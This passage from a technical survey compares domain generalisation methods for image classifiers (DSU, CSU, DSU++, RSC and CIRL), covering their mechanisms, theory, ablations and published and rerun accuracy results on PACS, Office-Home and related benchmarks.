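Li, Dai and colleagues replaced DSU's noise with simpler kinds. "Fixed" noise has the same standard deviation everywhere, whatever the batch contains.

| Noise added to the statistics | PACS accuracy | GTA5 to Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 79.0 | 37.0 |
| fixed, 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| fixed, 0.1 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| fixed, 0.01 | 79.3 | 40.1 |
| fixed, 0.001 | 79.1 | 38.9 |
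| Gaussian, average spread for all channels | 80.2 | 39.3 |
| uniform, within one spread of the original | 81.9 | 41.6 |
| DSU | 84.1 | 43.1 |

Noise of size 1 lowers accuracy on PACS below the baseline. A well-chosen fixed size gains 2.2 points on PACS, just over 40% of DSU's improvement, but the best size differs between the two tasks. Most of the rest of DSU's improvement seems to come from matching the noise to each channel. Using the batch's average spread for all channels does worse on PACS than fixed noise of 0.1, so measuring the spread helps only if each channel keeps its own value.

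Uniform noise between $-s$ and $s$ keeps the individual scales but never moves a statistic by more than its spread $s$. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that the unbounded range of the Gaussian helps. But their comparison also changes the strength of the noise, because the uniform noise has a standard deviation of only about $0.58s$, compared with $s$ for the Gaussian. A wider uniform distribution with standard deviation $s$ would have separated the two effects.

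DSU does not need a large batch to estimate the spread. It raised PACS accuracy from 81.0% to 84.9% with 16 images per batch, and from 75.6% to 80.4% with 256. The baseline is 2 points higher with 16 images than with the usual 64, a larger difference than the one between DSU and MixStyle.

Li, Hu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for scaling the noise by the spread. They analyse a linear predictor trained with squared error. In the simplest case, the predictor reads only the channel means and puts weight $w_c$ on channel $c$. DSU changes its output by $\sum_c w_c\,\epsilon_c\,s_{\mu,c}$. This change averages zero, so the expected error is the original error plus the variance of the change:

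$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(\hat x)-y)^2\big] = (f(x)-y)^2 + \sum_c w_c^2\, s_{\mu,c}^2 .$$

The added term penalises large weights on channels whose means vary a lot. Training can reduce it by relying less on those channels. It can also make their means more alike across images, because gradients flow through the spread. Zhou and colleagues blocked such gradients in MixStyle because they feared the network would undo the augmentation, whereas Li, Hu and colleagues consider the shrinking spread a benefit.

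A deep network is not linear, but the measurements are consistent with the linear case. With art paintings held out, the distance between source and target features fell from 1.22 under ERM to 0.77 under DSU. Each distance is in its own network's feature space, so part of the fall could come from DSU's features being smaller overall.

### Channels that vary together

DSU moves features in less usual directions than MixStyle. *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Benelmostafa and Baroud, 2026) compared nine methods in a shallow layer of an object detector trained on ordinary photographs. Measured by squared size, 68% of DSU's change lay outside the one-fifth of directions that carried most of the original features, compared with 55% for MixStyle. DSU's share was the highest of the nine methods. Its total change was smaller than MixStyle's, at 20% of the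 features' original size compared with 36%.

DSU can shift feature statistics in unusual directions without necessarily creating new domains. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) plots the statistics after each augmentation and finds that the source domain is still identifiable with DSU, as it is with MixStyle. This is expected because DSU centres its noise on each image's own statistics, so images from the same domain stay grouped around the same point.

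Unusual directions are not necessarily useful either. DSU draws the noise for each channel independently, although channels often vary together. Zhang and colleagues examined the channel statistics of 1,792 PACS images in the 128-channel second stage of a pretrained ResNet-18. The statistics of many channels were strongly correlated, and a few combinations of channels accounted for most of the variation. Independent noise can therefore produce combinations of statistics that no real style would have.

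Their alternative, Correlated Style Uncertainty (CSU), keeps the Gaussian noise but makes it follow the correlations in the batch. It replaces the separate spreads of the means with their covariance matrix, which records how every pair of channels varies together. It splits the matrix into eigenvectors $Q$, the directions of variation, and eigenvalues $\Lambda$, the variance along each. The shift is then

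$$\lambda\,\epsilon P, \qquad P = Q\Lambda^{1/2}Q^{\top},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a row of independent Gaussian draws and $\lambda$ is a random strength between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, as in MixStyle. CSU does the same for the standard deviations, with their own covariance matrix.

Suppose the means of two channels always rise and fall together, each with a spread of 2. If the random draws are 0.5 and −0.5, DSU raises one mean by 1 and lowers the other by 1, a combination that never occurs in the batch. In CSU, these draws cancel and neither mean moves. If both draws are 0.5, CSU raises both means by 1.4, before the random strength scales the shift down. CSU can go beyond the training images, but only along directions in which those images already differ.

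CSU reached 85.2% on PACS with a ResNet-18, against 84.1% for DSU, and 66.8% on Office-Home, against 66.1%. Over 20 runs on PACS in a slightly different setting, CSU's average had a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so chance in its own training is unlikely to explain the lead. However, the DSU scores come from the original paper, and CSU also adds the random strength $\lambda$. Without a version of DSU that has the same random strength, it is unclear how much the correlations contribute.

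CSU scored 96.3% on PACS photographs, 0.1 points below ERM. If that result holds, most of DSU's loss on photographs comes from the kind of noise it uses rather than from training on more varied styles in itself.

### Why DSU can act on the last stage

MixStyle falls below the baseline when applied to the last stage, but DSU did best with modules at all six positions in the network. Numbering the positions from 0 (the first convolution) to 5 (the last stage), Li, Dai and colleagues report PACS accuracy of 82.2% for positions 0 to 3, 83.1% for 1 to 4, 83.5% for 2 to 5 and 84.1% for all six. Moving from positions 1–4 to 2–5 replaces the pooling layer with the last stage, and it raised accuracy by 0.4 points on PACS and mIoU by 1.2 on Cityscapes. None of these settings showed a drop like MixStyle's, but the effect of adding only the last stage is unknown because they did not test positions 0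 to 4.

No experiment has established the reason. A likely one is that the classifier receives only the last stage's channel means, and MixStyle can replace these with the partner image's means. DSU only adds noise to these means, so they stay centred on the original image's values, and the noise averages out over many training steps.

Drawing the noise independently for each channel may also help keep an image's label correct. ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last stage. If each channel is measured in units of its own spread, two random images are typically about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ units apart. Along the line between them, DSU's noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, so moving one image halfway to the other would take a draw 16 standard deviations from zero, which in practice never happens. The noise has a typical length of about 23 units, but almost none of it is in the direction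 of any particular image of another class.

Results with CSU give some indication of which explanation matters more. CSU's noise follows the directions in which images differ, and in the last stage they differ largely by class. Yet Zhang and colleagues got their best PACS result with modules at all six places and their best Office-Home result with the last four. They credit the preserved correlations, but DSU also works at the last stage without preserving them. Both methods centre the noise on the image's own statistics, which makes centring the better explanation, although CSU's random strength also weakens many of its shifts.

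### Correcting the statistics at test time

DSU prepares the network for unfamiliar statistics but leaves test images as they are. Li, Hu and colleagues add a correction at test time and call the combination DSU++. For each channel, DSU++ stores the average and spread of the means and standard deviations in the training data. If a test image's statistic lies more than one spread from the training average, DSU++ moves it halfway towards the edge of that range.

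For example, if the training average is 4 and the spread is 2, the range runs from 2 to 6. A test image with a channel mean of 10 is 4 above the range, so DSU++ lowers its mean to 8. A mean of 5 is within the range and stays unchanged. DSU++ corrects one test image at a time and does not retrain the network.

DSU++ raised accuracy on PACS from DSU's 84.1% to 85.2%, mIoU on GTA5 to Cityscapes from 43.1 to 43.6, and mAP on Market1501 to Duke from 32.0 to 33.3. Applied without DSU to an ordinary ERM network, the correction raised PACS accuracy from 79.0% to 82.3%, close to MixStyle's 82.8%, with no augmentation of the statistics during training. This is direct evidence that shifted channel statistics cause a substantial part of ERM's errors on PACS. On re-identification, the correction alone gained only 1.3 points, compared with 6.2 for DSU alone, so most of DSU's benefit there must come from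 what the network learns during training.

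## RSC: muting the features a classifier relies on most

MixStyle and DSU assume that domains differ in their channel means and standard deviations. RSC instead targets the features the classifier relies on most. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. They argued that a network tends to rely on the features that best predict the label in its training data, which may be missing or misleading in other domains. During training, RSC repeatedly finds those features, sets them to zero and makes the network classify the image without them. It needs no domain labels, adds no parameters and does not change the network at test time.

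If a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them, muting the features that respond to grass forces it to use something else, such as the animal's shape, to lower its loss. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, a 2022 paper by Huang, Wang and colleagues, states the underlying assumption that learning all the predictive features, not just the strongest, helps on unfamiliar data.

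### Locate, mute, update

RSC works on the features $z$ from the last stage of the backbone. Let $s_y(z)$ be the classifier's score for the correct class $y$, before scores are turned into probabilities. Each training step has three parts.

1. **Locate.** Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every feature, $g_i = \partial s_y/\partial z_i$. Find the threshold $q_p$ that the top $p$ per cent of these gradients reach.
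2. **Mute.** Set the features at or above the threshold to zero:
$$m_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g_i \ge q_p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde z_i = m_i z_i .$$
3. **Update.** Classify the muted features $\tilde z$, compute the usual loss, and use it to update the whole network.

Suppose a linear classifier has five features and $p$ is 40, so RSC mutes two of them. The score's gradient with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, and the feature's contribution to the score is its value times that weight.

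| Feature | Value | Gradient | Contribution to score | Mask | Value after muting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 |

The score falls from 2.9 to 1.1. If there is one other class and its score is always 0, the probability of the correct class falls from 95% to 75%. The classifier's weights on features 1 and 3 get no update from this image. The updates to the weights on the other three features are nearly five times as large as without muting, because their size is proportional to the remaining error, which has grown from 5% to 25%. RSC therefore trains the weaker features more by temporarily withholding the dominant ones, not by penalising them.

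The 2022 paper describes RSC as training against the worst possible mask:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{m}\; \ell\big(h(m\odot z_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $m$ may mute only a fixed share of the features. RSC only approximates this maximum. The damage from muting a feature depends on its value as well as its gradient, and RSC ranks by gradient alone. In the example, the worst choice is features 3 and 5, which would leave a score of 0.9. RSC keeps feature 5 because its gradient is small, although it contributes more than feature 1.

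### Muting positions and muting channels

For a ResNet-18, $z$ is an array of 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers. RSC ranks whole positions or whole channels rather than individual numbers. The spatial version averages the gradient over the 512 channels, which leaves one value for each of the 49 positions, and mutes the highest-ranked positions in every channel. The channel version averages over the 49 positions, which leaves 512 values, and mutes the highest-ranked channels. With $p$ at one third, the spatial version mutes about 16 positions and the channel version about 171 channels. The full method picks one of the two versions at random each time.

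The spatial version runs into a difficulty that Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, noticed when he examined the method and its code. A ResNet averages each channel over all positions before the linear classifier, so the score is

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_c w_{yc}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial z_{c,h,w}} = \frac{w_{yc}}{49}.$$

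The gradient is the same at every position, so it can't be used to rank positions. According to Schmidt, the paper doesn't mention this, but the official code works around it by taking the gradients one convolutional layer earlier and halving their resolution to fit the 7 by 7 grid.

By the same formula, the channel version ranks channels only by the weights $w_{yc}$, so at any given point in training it mutes the same channels for every giraffe image. Some of those channels may be close to zero in a particular image, and muting them there has almost no effect.

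RSC mutes features in only some of the images in each batch. Huang and colleagues took this idea from curriculum dropout, which starts by training on intact features so that the network can learn the basic clues first. In the procedure Schmidt describes, RSC first mutes features in every image and measures how far the probability of the correct class falls. It then keeps the mask only for the images with the largest falls, which make up one third of the batch in the final settings.

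### What the theory covers

Huang and colleagues give a bound on how well the method generalises, under four conditions. Training chooses from a finite set $\Theta$ of classifiers. The features below the top layer are fixed. One concept, meaning one rule that leads from features to labels, is valid in all domains. Finally, muting makes little difference to the loss. The size of that difference is $\xi(p)$. With $n$ training examples and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the training loss and the best achievable loss is then, apart from constants, at most

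$$\big(2\xi(p)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta|+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If $\xi(p)$ is zero, this is the ordinary bound for training and test data from the same distribution. The bound is therefore tighter when the classifier does nearly as well without the features it relies on most, which is what RSC trains it to do.

For a real network, the bound is too large to be informative. A ResNet-18 for PACS has 512 × 7 = 3,584 weights in its top layer. If each is a 32-bit number, $\log|\Theta|$ is about 79,500. PACS has at most 8,321 source images, so the square root is about 3 even with $\xi(p)=0$, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

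A second result is meant to show that training narrows the gap between muted and unmuted loss. Write $L$ for the loss on the original features, and suppose that the loss on the muted ones is $\gamma L$, with $\gamma$ above 1. A small update of size $\eta$ along the gradient $G$ of the muted loss lowers that loss by $\eta\lVert G\rVert^2$ and the original loss by $\eta\lVert G\rVert^2/\gamma$. The gap then shrinks by

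$$\eta\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)\lVert G\rVert^2 .$$

The proof treats $\gamma$ as a constant, but $\gamma$ depends on the weights and on which features are muted, and both change during training. If $\gamma$ were constant, the gap would always equal $(\gamma-1)L$, so anything that lowered the training loss, including ERM, would narrow the gap.

The fixed-feature condition leaves out RSC's updates to the whole backbone. The hope is that the backbone will develop new features when it cannot use the old ones. Neither result shows that a deep network does this, or that the new features would be valid in another domain. The dominant feature may also have been the right one to use, in which case muting it trains the network to use worse ones.

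### Published results

The case for RSC therefore rests on experiments. Huang and colleagues reported the following accuracies, in per cent. The first five rows are averages over held-out domains.

| Test | Backbone | ERM | RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | AlexNet | 71.52 | 76.05 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 79.94 | 85.15 |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 83.29 | 87.83 |
| VLCS | AlexNet | 72.76 | 75.43 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 60.51 | 63.12 |
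| ImageNet-Sketch | AlexNet | 12.04 | 16.12 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 77.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 78.23 |

On PACS with ResNet-18, sketches account for about half of RSC's gain, with accuracy on them rising from 70.6% to 80.9%. Accuracy on photographs falls by 0.3 points. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 sketch-like pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the network trains only on ImageNet's photographs. RSC's relative gain on ImageNet-Sketch is large, but the network still misclassifies five out of six pictures.

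The last two rows involve no change of domain, so RSC appears to help on familiar data too. However, longer training can also produce a gain of one point. Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and got 77.1%, almost the same as RSC's 77.18%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of features to mute needs to be guided by the gradient. They used the spatial version on PACS and muted half of the positions in half of the images. Accuracy was 81.05% when they muted positions at random, 82.03% when they muted those with the highest activations, and 82.91% when they muted those with the highest gradients. The baseline was 79.94%, so random muting accounts for about a third of the gradient version's improvement, and ranking by gradient adds a little less than a percentage point over ranking by activation.

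With positions and channels combined, the differences are larger: 81.22% for random muting, 82.91% for activations and 85.15% for gradients. DropBlock got 82.46% in the same comparison, but Zhou and colleagues measured only 79.2% for it on the same dataset, PACS. This 3-point difference between research groups is larger than the difference between muting by gradient and muting by activation.

### Settings chosen on the test domains

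The 85.15% is the end of a series of comparisons on PACS with ResNet-18. Each took over the best setting from the one before.

| What varied | Average accuracy on the held-out domains |
|---|---|
| share of positions muted | 66.7%: 81.97; 50%: 82.91; **33.3%: 83.95**; 25%: 83.46; 20%: 83.18; 13.7%: 82.84 |
| share of the batch treated | 50%: 83.95; **33.3%: 84.17**; 25%: 83.78 |
| version | spatial only: 84.17; **spatial and channel: 85.15** |

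The accuracies in this table are for the target domains also used for the headline result, so choosing settings by them is a form of oracle selection. Someone with only the source domains would not have known that a third was the best share to mute, or that adding the channel version would help. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points between the first gradient-based setting and the last, out of a total gain of 5.2 points over ERM.

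Some of those 2.2 points are probably real. Accuracy rises smoothly to a peak at one third and then falls smoothly, which would be unlikely if the differences were all noise. But luck tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores. When Schmidt ran the official code five times, the PACS average had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs. If six settings were equally good and their scores varied that much, the highest score would on average be 0.8 points above the true value. That inflation should disappear when someone retrains the network with the same settings. Any real advantage from choosing settings that suit these target domains would remain, so even an independent rerun on PACS could still overstate the gain on other domains.

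### Conflicting scores

Several groups retrained RSC, and none reached 85.15%. Stable results are hard to get on PACS. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) reports its PACS results only in the appendix, citing inconsistent published comparisons and the sensitivity of scores to the learning rate, its schedule and the optimiser.

| Source of the RSC score | PACS, ResNet-18 | PACS, ResNet-50 |
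|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, paper | 85.15 | 87.83 |
| Nuriel and colleagues, rerun | 81.67 | 84.38 |
| *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, rerun | 82.40 | 85.20 |
| Schmidt, mean of five reruns | 83.1 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, released models | 86.4 | – |

Nuriel and colleagues used the official code with its default configuration. The rerun in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* used the official code and the original hyperparameters. Its ResNet-18 ERM baseline has the same average as Huang and colleagues', 79.94%, but RSC improves on it by 2.5 points rather than 5.2. With ResNet-50, RSC's gain over the rerun's ERM baseline is 1.1 points.

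Schmidt's averages ranged from 82.6% to 84.0% across five runs. Taking the best run for each domain gives an average of only 84.2%, so an unlucky seed is a poor explanation for the shortfall. On sketches he got 80.8%, almost exactly the original result, while the other two groups got 76.0% and 76.8%.

All three groups found that RSC lowers accuracy on photographs, which the original results hardly show. Their ResNet-18 scores lie between 93.7% and 94.4%, compared with 96.0% in the RSC paper and about 96% for ERM. In the Fourier paper's rerun with ResNet-50, RSC scores 2.5 points below the baseline on photographs and 5.5 points above it on sketches. Much like DSU, RSC seems to lose some accuracy on familiar-looking images and gain a good deal more on unfamiliar ones.

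The Fourier paper suggests that different hardware caused the difference in results. Huang and colleagues similarly say in their code repository that matching their results takes the same software, hardware and random seed. For other machines they recommend some retuning, such as a larger batch and early stopping. They later made RSC introduce the muting gradually to reduce fluctuation. The models they released score 86.4% on average, so the high numbers are attainable, but a user can't predict the result of a new training run from one saved model per domain.

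Hardware alone is not a very convincing explanation, because it should raise results about as often as it lowers them, and every rerun came out lower. Selection on the test domains would explain that direction. The groups that reran RSC did have a stake in the result, since each was proposing its own method, and RSC's published score on PACS with ResNet-18 would have beaten both Nuriel and colleagues' pAdaIN (82.51%) and the Fourier method (84.51%). Still, all three groups found lower scores, and the 85.2% for RSC with ResNet-50 that *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) quotes under DomainBed's protocol is also consistent with a lower figure. The most reasonable estimate is a gain of 2 to 3 points on PACS with ResNet-18. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a separate comparison on several datasets, also ranked RSC above ERM where the domains differ mainly in style.

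Some later papers cite the original RSC score and others cite a rerun, and the choice changes how their own methods compare. Li, Dai and colleagues list RSC at 81.7% in their comparison table for DSU, marked as the figure reproduced by Nuriel and colleagues. DSU scores 84.1%, more than 2 points higher than that figure but a point lower than the original. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, use the original 85.15%. Their method, CIRL, trains a mask to find the weakest features instead of the strongest. It scores 86.32%, which is 1.2 points above the published RSC score and more than 3 above any of the reruns.

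On Office-Home, the reported scores for RSC are close, but the baselines differ. Huang and colleagues published 63.12%, a gain of 2.6 points over their ERM baseline of 60.51%. The Fourier paper's rerun of RSC scored 63.23%. In Lv and colleagues' table, the baseline is 64.72%, and RSC is 1.6 points below it. The higher baseline is more credible because the MixStyle and DSU papers also report ERM between 64 and 65% with the same backbone. Compared with that baseline, the rerun of RSC loses accuracy in all four domains. The largest loss is 4.2 points on clipart, where MixStyle and DSU gain the most.

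## CIRL: causal assumptions turned into training losses

RSC trains a network to use more than its strongest features, but it has no way to test whether those features were the wrong ones. CIRL starts from assumptions about which properties of an image determine its label, and trains the features to behave as those properties should. Lv and colleagues describe a dataset where every giraffe stands on grass. Statistics from that dataset cannot show that the neck matters and the grass does not, so the distinction has to come from an assumption.

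### The causal model

A structural causal model lists the variables in a problem and gives each one an equation that produces it from its causes. In CIRL's model, two groups of unobserved properties produce the image $X$. The causal factors $S$ also determine the label $Y$, while the non-causal factors $U$ do not:

$$X = f(S,U,V_1), \qquad Y = h(S,V_2).$$

Here $f$ and $h$ are unknown functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are random noise, and $S$ and $U$ are independent. For digits, $S$ would include the shape and $U$ the style of handwriting. The function $h$ is the same in every domain, so a classifier that could recover $S$ from the image would work in all of them. Many causal methods for domain generalisation use this kind of graph, according to a survey by Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), *Domain Generalization*.

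An intervention gives a variable a new value without changing its causes, and the change carries through to the variable's effects. Rewriting a 7 in someone else's handwriting is an intervention on $U$. The image changes, but the shape and the label stay the same.

Because $S$ is not observed directly, Lv and colleagues train features to have three properties that they argue causal factors must have, rather than trying to recover $S$ itself. They describe the resulting features as a "mimic" of the causal factors.

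- Separation: an intervention on $U$ leaves the features unchanged.
- Independence: no feature carries information about another.
- Sufficiency: together, the features contain everything in the image that determines the label.

### Mixing Fourier amplitudes

Separation requires interventions on $U$. CIRL imitates them with amplitude mixing, a data augmentation technique from FACT (*A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*).

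A Fourier transform writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of waves. Every wave has an amplitude $A$, which is its strength, and a phase $P$, which fixes where its crests lie. CIRL picks a second image $x'$ at random from the source domains and mixes the amplitudes:

$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,A(x'), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0,\eta).$$

CIRL then combines $\hat A$ with the original phase $P(x)$, inverts the transform, and gives the new image the label of $x$. If a wave has amplitude 10 in the first image and 4 in the second, a weight of 0.5 changes the amplitude to 7 and leaves the wave's crests in place. The setting $\eta$ limits the strength of the mixing.

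CIRL keeps the phase because it holds most of the visible structure. A picture of a house is still recognisable when rebuilt from its phase alone, but not from its amplitude alone. The Fourier paper also compared phase-only pictures with the output of a standard edge detector and found a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

Amplitude mixing is closely related to MixStyle, because the amplitudes fix the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel:

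$$\mu = \frac{A(0,0)}{HW}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{(HW)^2}\sum_{(u,v)\neq(0,0)} A(u,v)^2 .$$

The indices $u$ and $v$ give a wave's vertical and horizontal frequency. Mixing amplitudes therefore changes the same two statistics as MixStyle, but in the pixels instead of the features. It also changes the balance between coarse and fine patterns.

Unlike MixStyle, amplitude mixing does not depend on partners from other domains. On PACS, CIRL scored 86.2% with partners from the same domain, 86.0% with partners from different domains and 86.3% with random ones, and FACT's scores were similarly close. In FACT's tests, multiplying the amplitudes by random noise, with no partner image, raised the baseline to 83.40%, almost the same as mixing (83.44%). The benefit seems to come from disturbing the amplitudes in general, not from giving an image the style of another domain.

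### The correlation matrix

The backbone turns every original image and its altered version into $N$ features. CIRL standardises each feature over the batch. It then computes the correlation between feature $i$ in the original images, $\tilde r_i^{\,o}$, and feature $j$ in the altered ones, $\tilde r_j^{\,a}$, and compares the resulting matrix with the identity matrix $I$:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\langle \tilde r_i^{\,o},\, \tilde r_j^{\,a}\rangle}{\lVert \tilde r_i^{\,o}\rVert\,\lVert \tilde r_j^{\,a}\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Fac}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j}\,(C_{ij}-I_{ij})^2 .$$

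This factorisation loss encourages both separation and independence. A diagonal entry of 1 means that altering the amplitudes leaves the feature's pattern over the batch unchanged. An off-diagonal entry of 0 means that two features are uncorrelated.

Suppose a batch contains two giraffes on grass and two elephants on sand, and the network has two features. Feature 1 responds to a long neck and feature 2 to the colour green. Altering the images leaves the animals' necks unchanged but removes the green from one giraffe image and adds some to one elephant image.

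| Image | Feature 1, original | Feature 1, altered | Feature 2, original | Feature 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| giraffe B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| elephant A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| elephant B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Multiplying the columns row by row and averaging gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Fac}} = \tfrac12\,(0+0+1+1) = 1 .$$

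Both errors come from the colour feature. Its diagonal entry is 0 because the alteration scrambled it, and the lower-left entry is 1 because colour duplicated the neck feature in the original images.

The loss would fall to zero if feature 2 were replaced by one with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 in both versions, such as whether the animal faces left. But that feature does not help tell giraffes from elephants. Feature 1 already separates the two classes, so any feature uncorrelated with it must have the same average in both classes.

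This conflict between independence and sufficiency is general. With $K$ classes and uncorrelated features, let $p_i$ be the share of feature $i$'s variance that lies between the class averages. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \le K-1,$$

because $K$ averages span at most $K-1$ directions. For the seven classes of PACS, the 512 features of a ResNet-18 share a total of 6, or 1.2% each on average. A classifier can still add up many weak features, but they cannot all be uncorrelated and individually strong.

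The batch size also limits how far the loss can reduce correlations between features. With the 16-image batches used for PACS, 512 perfectly stable features must have a typical correlation of at least 0.25 with one another, because 16 images are too few to make them all uncorrelated.

### The adversarial mask

An ordinary classification loss can be low even when many features contribute little. To make more of them useful, CIRL adds a small three-layer network, the masker, which divides each image's features $r$ into a superior and an inferior group. The superior group contains 60% of the features on PACS and Digits-DG, and 80% on Office-Home.

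The masker makes the division with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which approximates a random yes-or-no choice in a way that lets gradients through. The result is a mask $m$ with values close to 1 for superior features and close to 0 for inferior ones. Two classifiers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each predict the label from one group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \ell\big(h_1(r\odot m),\,y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{inf}} = \ell\big(h_2(r\odot(1-m)),\,y\big).$$

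CIRL adds up both losses over the original and the altered image. The two sides of the training then have different goals:

$$\text{masker:}\;\; \min\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{inf}}, \qquad \text{backbone and classifiers:}\;\; \min\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{inf}}+\tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fac}} .$$

The masker learns to put the least useful features in the inferior group, so that $h_2$ classifies poorly from them. The backbone learns to make those features more predictive, and the factorisation loss, with weight $\tau$, discourages it from copying the superior features to do so. CIRL thus trains the weak features with their own classifier and loss, whereas RSC hides the strong ones. At test time, CIRL drops the masker and $h_2$, and $h_1$ classifies from all the features.

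### Published results

The main text of the CIRL paper describes the networks for PACS and Office-Home as trained "from scratch", but the supplement lists ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. Only the small network for Digits-DG starts from random weights. The results are therefore comparable with those of the other methods in this respect.

| Test (accuracy in per cent) | ERM | FACT | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
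| PACS, ResNet-18 | 79.94 | 85.69 | 86.32 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 84.08 | 89.62 | 90.12 |
| Digits-DG | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 64.72 | 66.56 | 67.12 |
| mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 60.50 | – | 66.13 |

With ResNet-18 on PACS, CIRL raises accuracy from 69.5% to 82.7% on sketches, from 77.6% to 86.1% on art paintings and from 76.8% to 80.6% on cartoons. Accuracy on photographs stays at 95.9%, whereas it fell with DSU and in the reruns of RSC. On Office-Home, CIRL improves accuracy on all four domains by between 1.6 and 3.6 points, whereas MixStyle improved it only on clipart.

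FACT is the most informative comparison because it uses the same amplitude mixing without a causal model. It adds a consistency loss that involves a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the main network's. Write $f$ for the main network's predictions, $f_t$ for the teacher's and $\hat x$ for the altered image. FACT minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(\hat x),y)+\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat x)\,\Vert\, f_t(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f_t(\hat x)\big)\Big],$$

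where KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, after softening both. FACT thus requires stable predictions, and CIRL requires stable features.

CIRL outperforms FACT by 0.5 to 1.0 points on PACS, Digits-DG and Office-Home. Within Digits-DG, it scores about 4 points higher than FACT on both MNIST-M and SVHN, but 1.8 lower on MNIST and 2.6 lower on SYN.

The size of CIRL's lead over FACT on PACS depends on how each group chose its checkpoints. The Fourier paper reports two sets of scores for FACT. With models chosen on source data, FACT scored 84.51% and 88.15%. With the best models chosen on the test data, it scored 85.69% and 89.62%. The Fourier paper marks theCIRL tables' figures, the higher pair, as chosen on test data, but CIRL's tables omit the mark.

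Lv and colleagues report using source validation data to set the mask size and $\tau$, but do not say how they picked the checkpoint. CIRL's real lead over FACT on PACS is about 2 points if they used source data for that too, or the published half point or so if they used target data. Random variation between runs probably does not explain even the smaller lead, since the reported spreads imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 points for CIRL's ResNet-18 average.

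CIRL's lead over existing methods is largest on mini-DomainNet, a subset of DomainNet with 140,000 images, 126 classes and four domains. CORAL, which makes the correlations between features similar across domains, came second with 62.87%. The comparison omits FACT, so it does not show how much of CIRL's gain comes from amplitude mixing.

Results on the full DomainNet suggest that mixing might contribute little. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* reports 42.6% for FACT and 44.0% for ERM on this dataset, and FACT scores lower in all four domains that mini-DomainNet uses. The ERM score comes from a different paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

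Lv and colleagues also compare CIRL with MatchDG, an earlier causal method by Mahajan, Tople and Sharma. MatchDG trains a network to give similar features to images of the same object from different domains. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* points out that most datasets do not record which images share an object. CIRL does not need this information because it creates a second version of each image.

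MatchDG scored 84.56% on PACS with ResNet-18 and 86.11% with ResNet-50, 1.8 and 4.0 points below CIRL. Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to CIRL's more explicit causal formulation. But FACT, which has no causal model, equals MatchDG on ResNet-18 and beats it by 2 points on ResNet-50, even with models chosen on source data. Better augmentation could therefore explain much of CIRL's advantage.

### How much each part adds

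Lv and colleagues switched parts of CIRL on and off on PACS with ResNet-18.

| Amplitude mixing | Factorisation loss | Adversarial mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 79.94 |
| yes | – | – | 84.99 |
| – | yes | – | 83.05 |
| yes | yes | – | 85.43 |
| – | yes | yes | 84.64 |
| yes | yes | yes | 86.32 |

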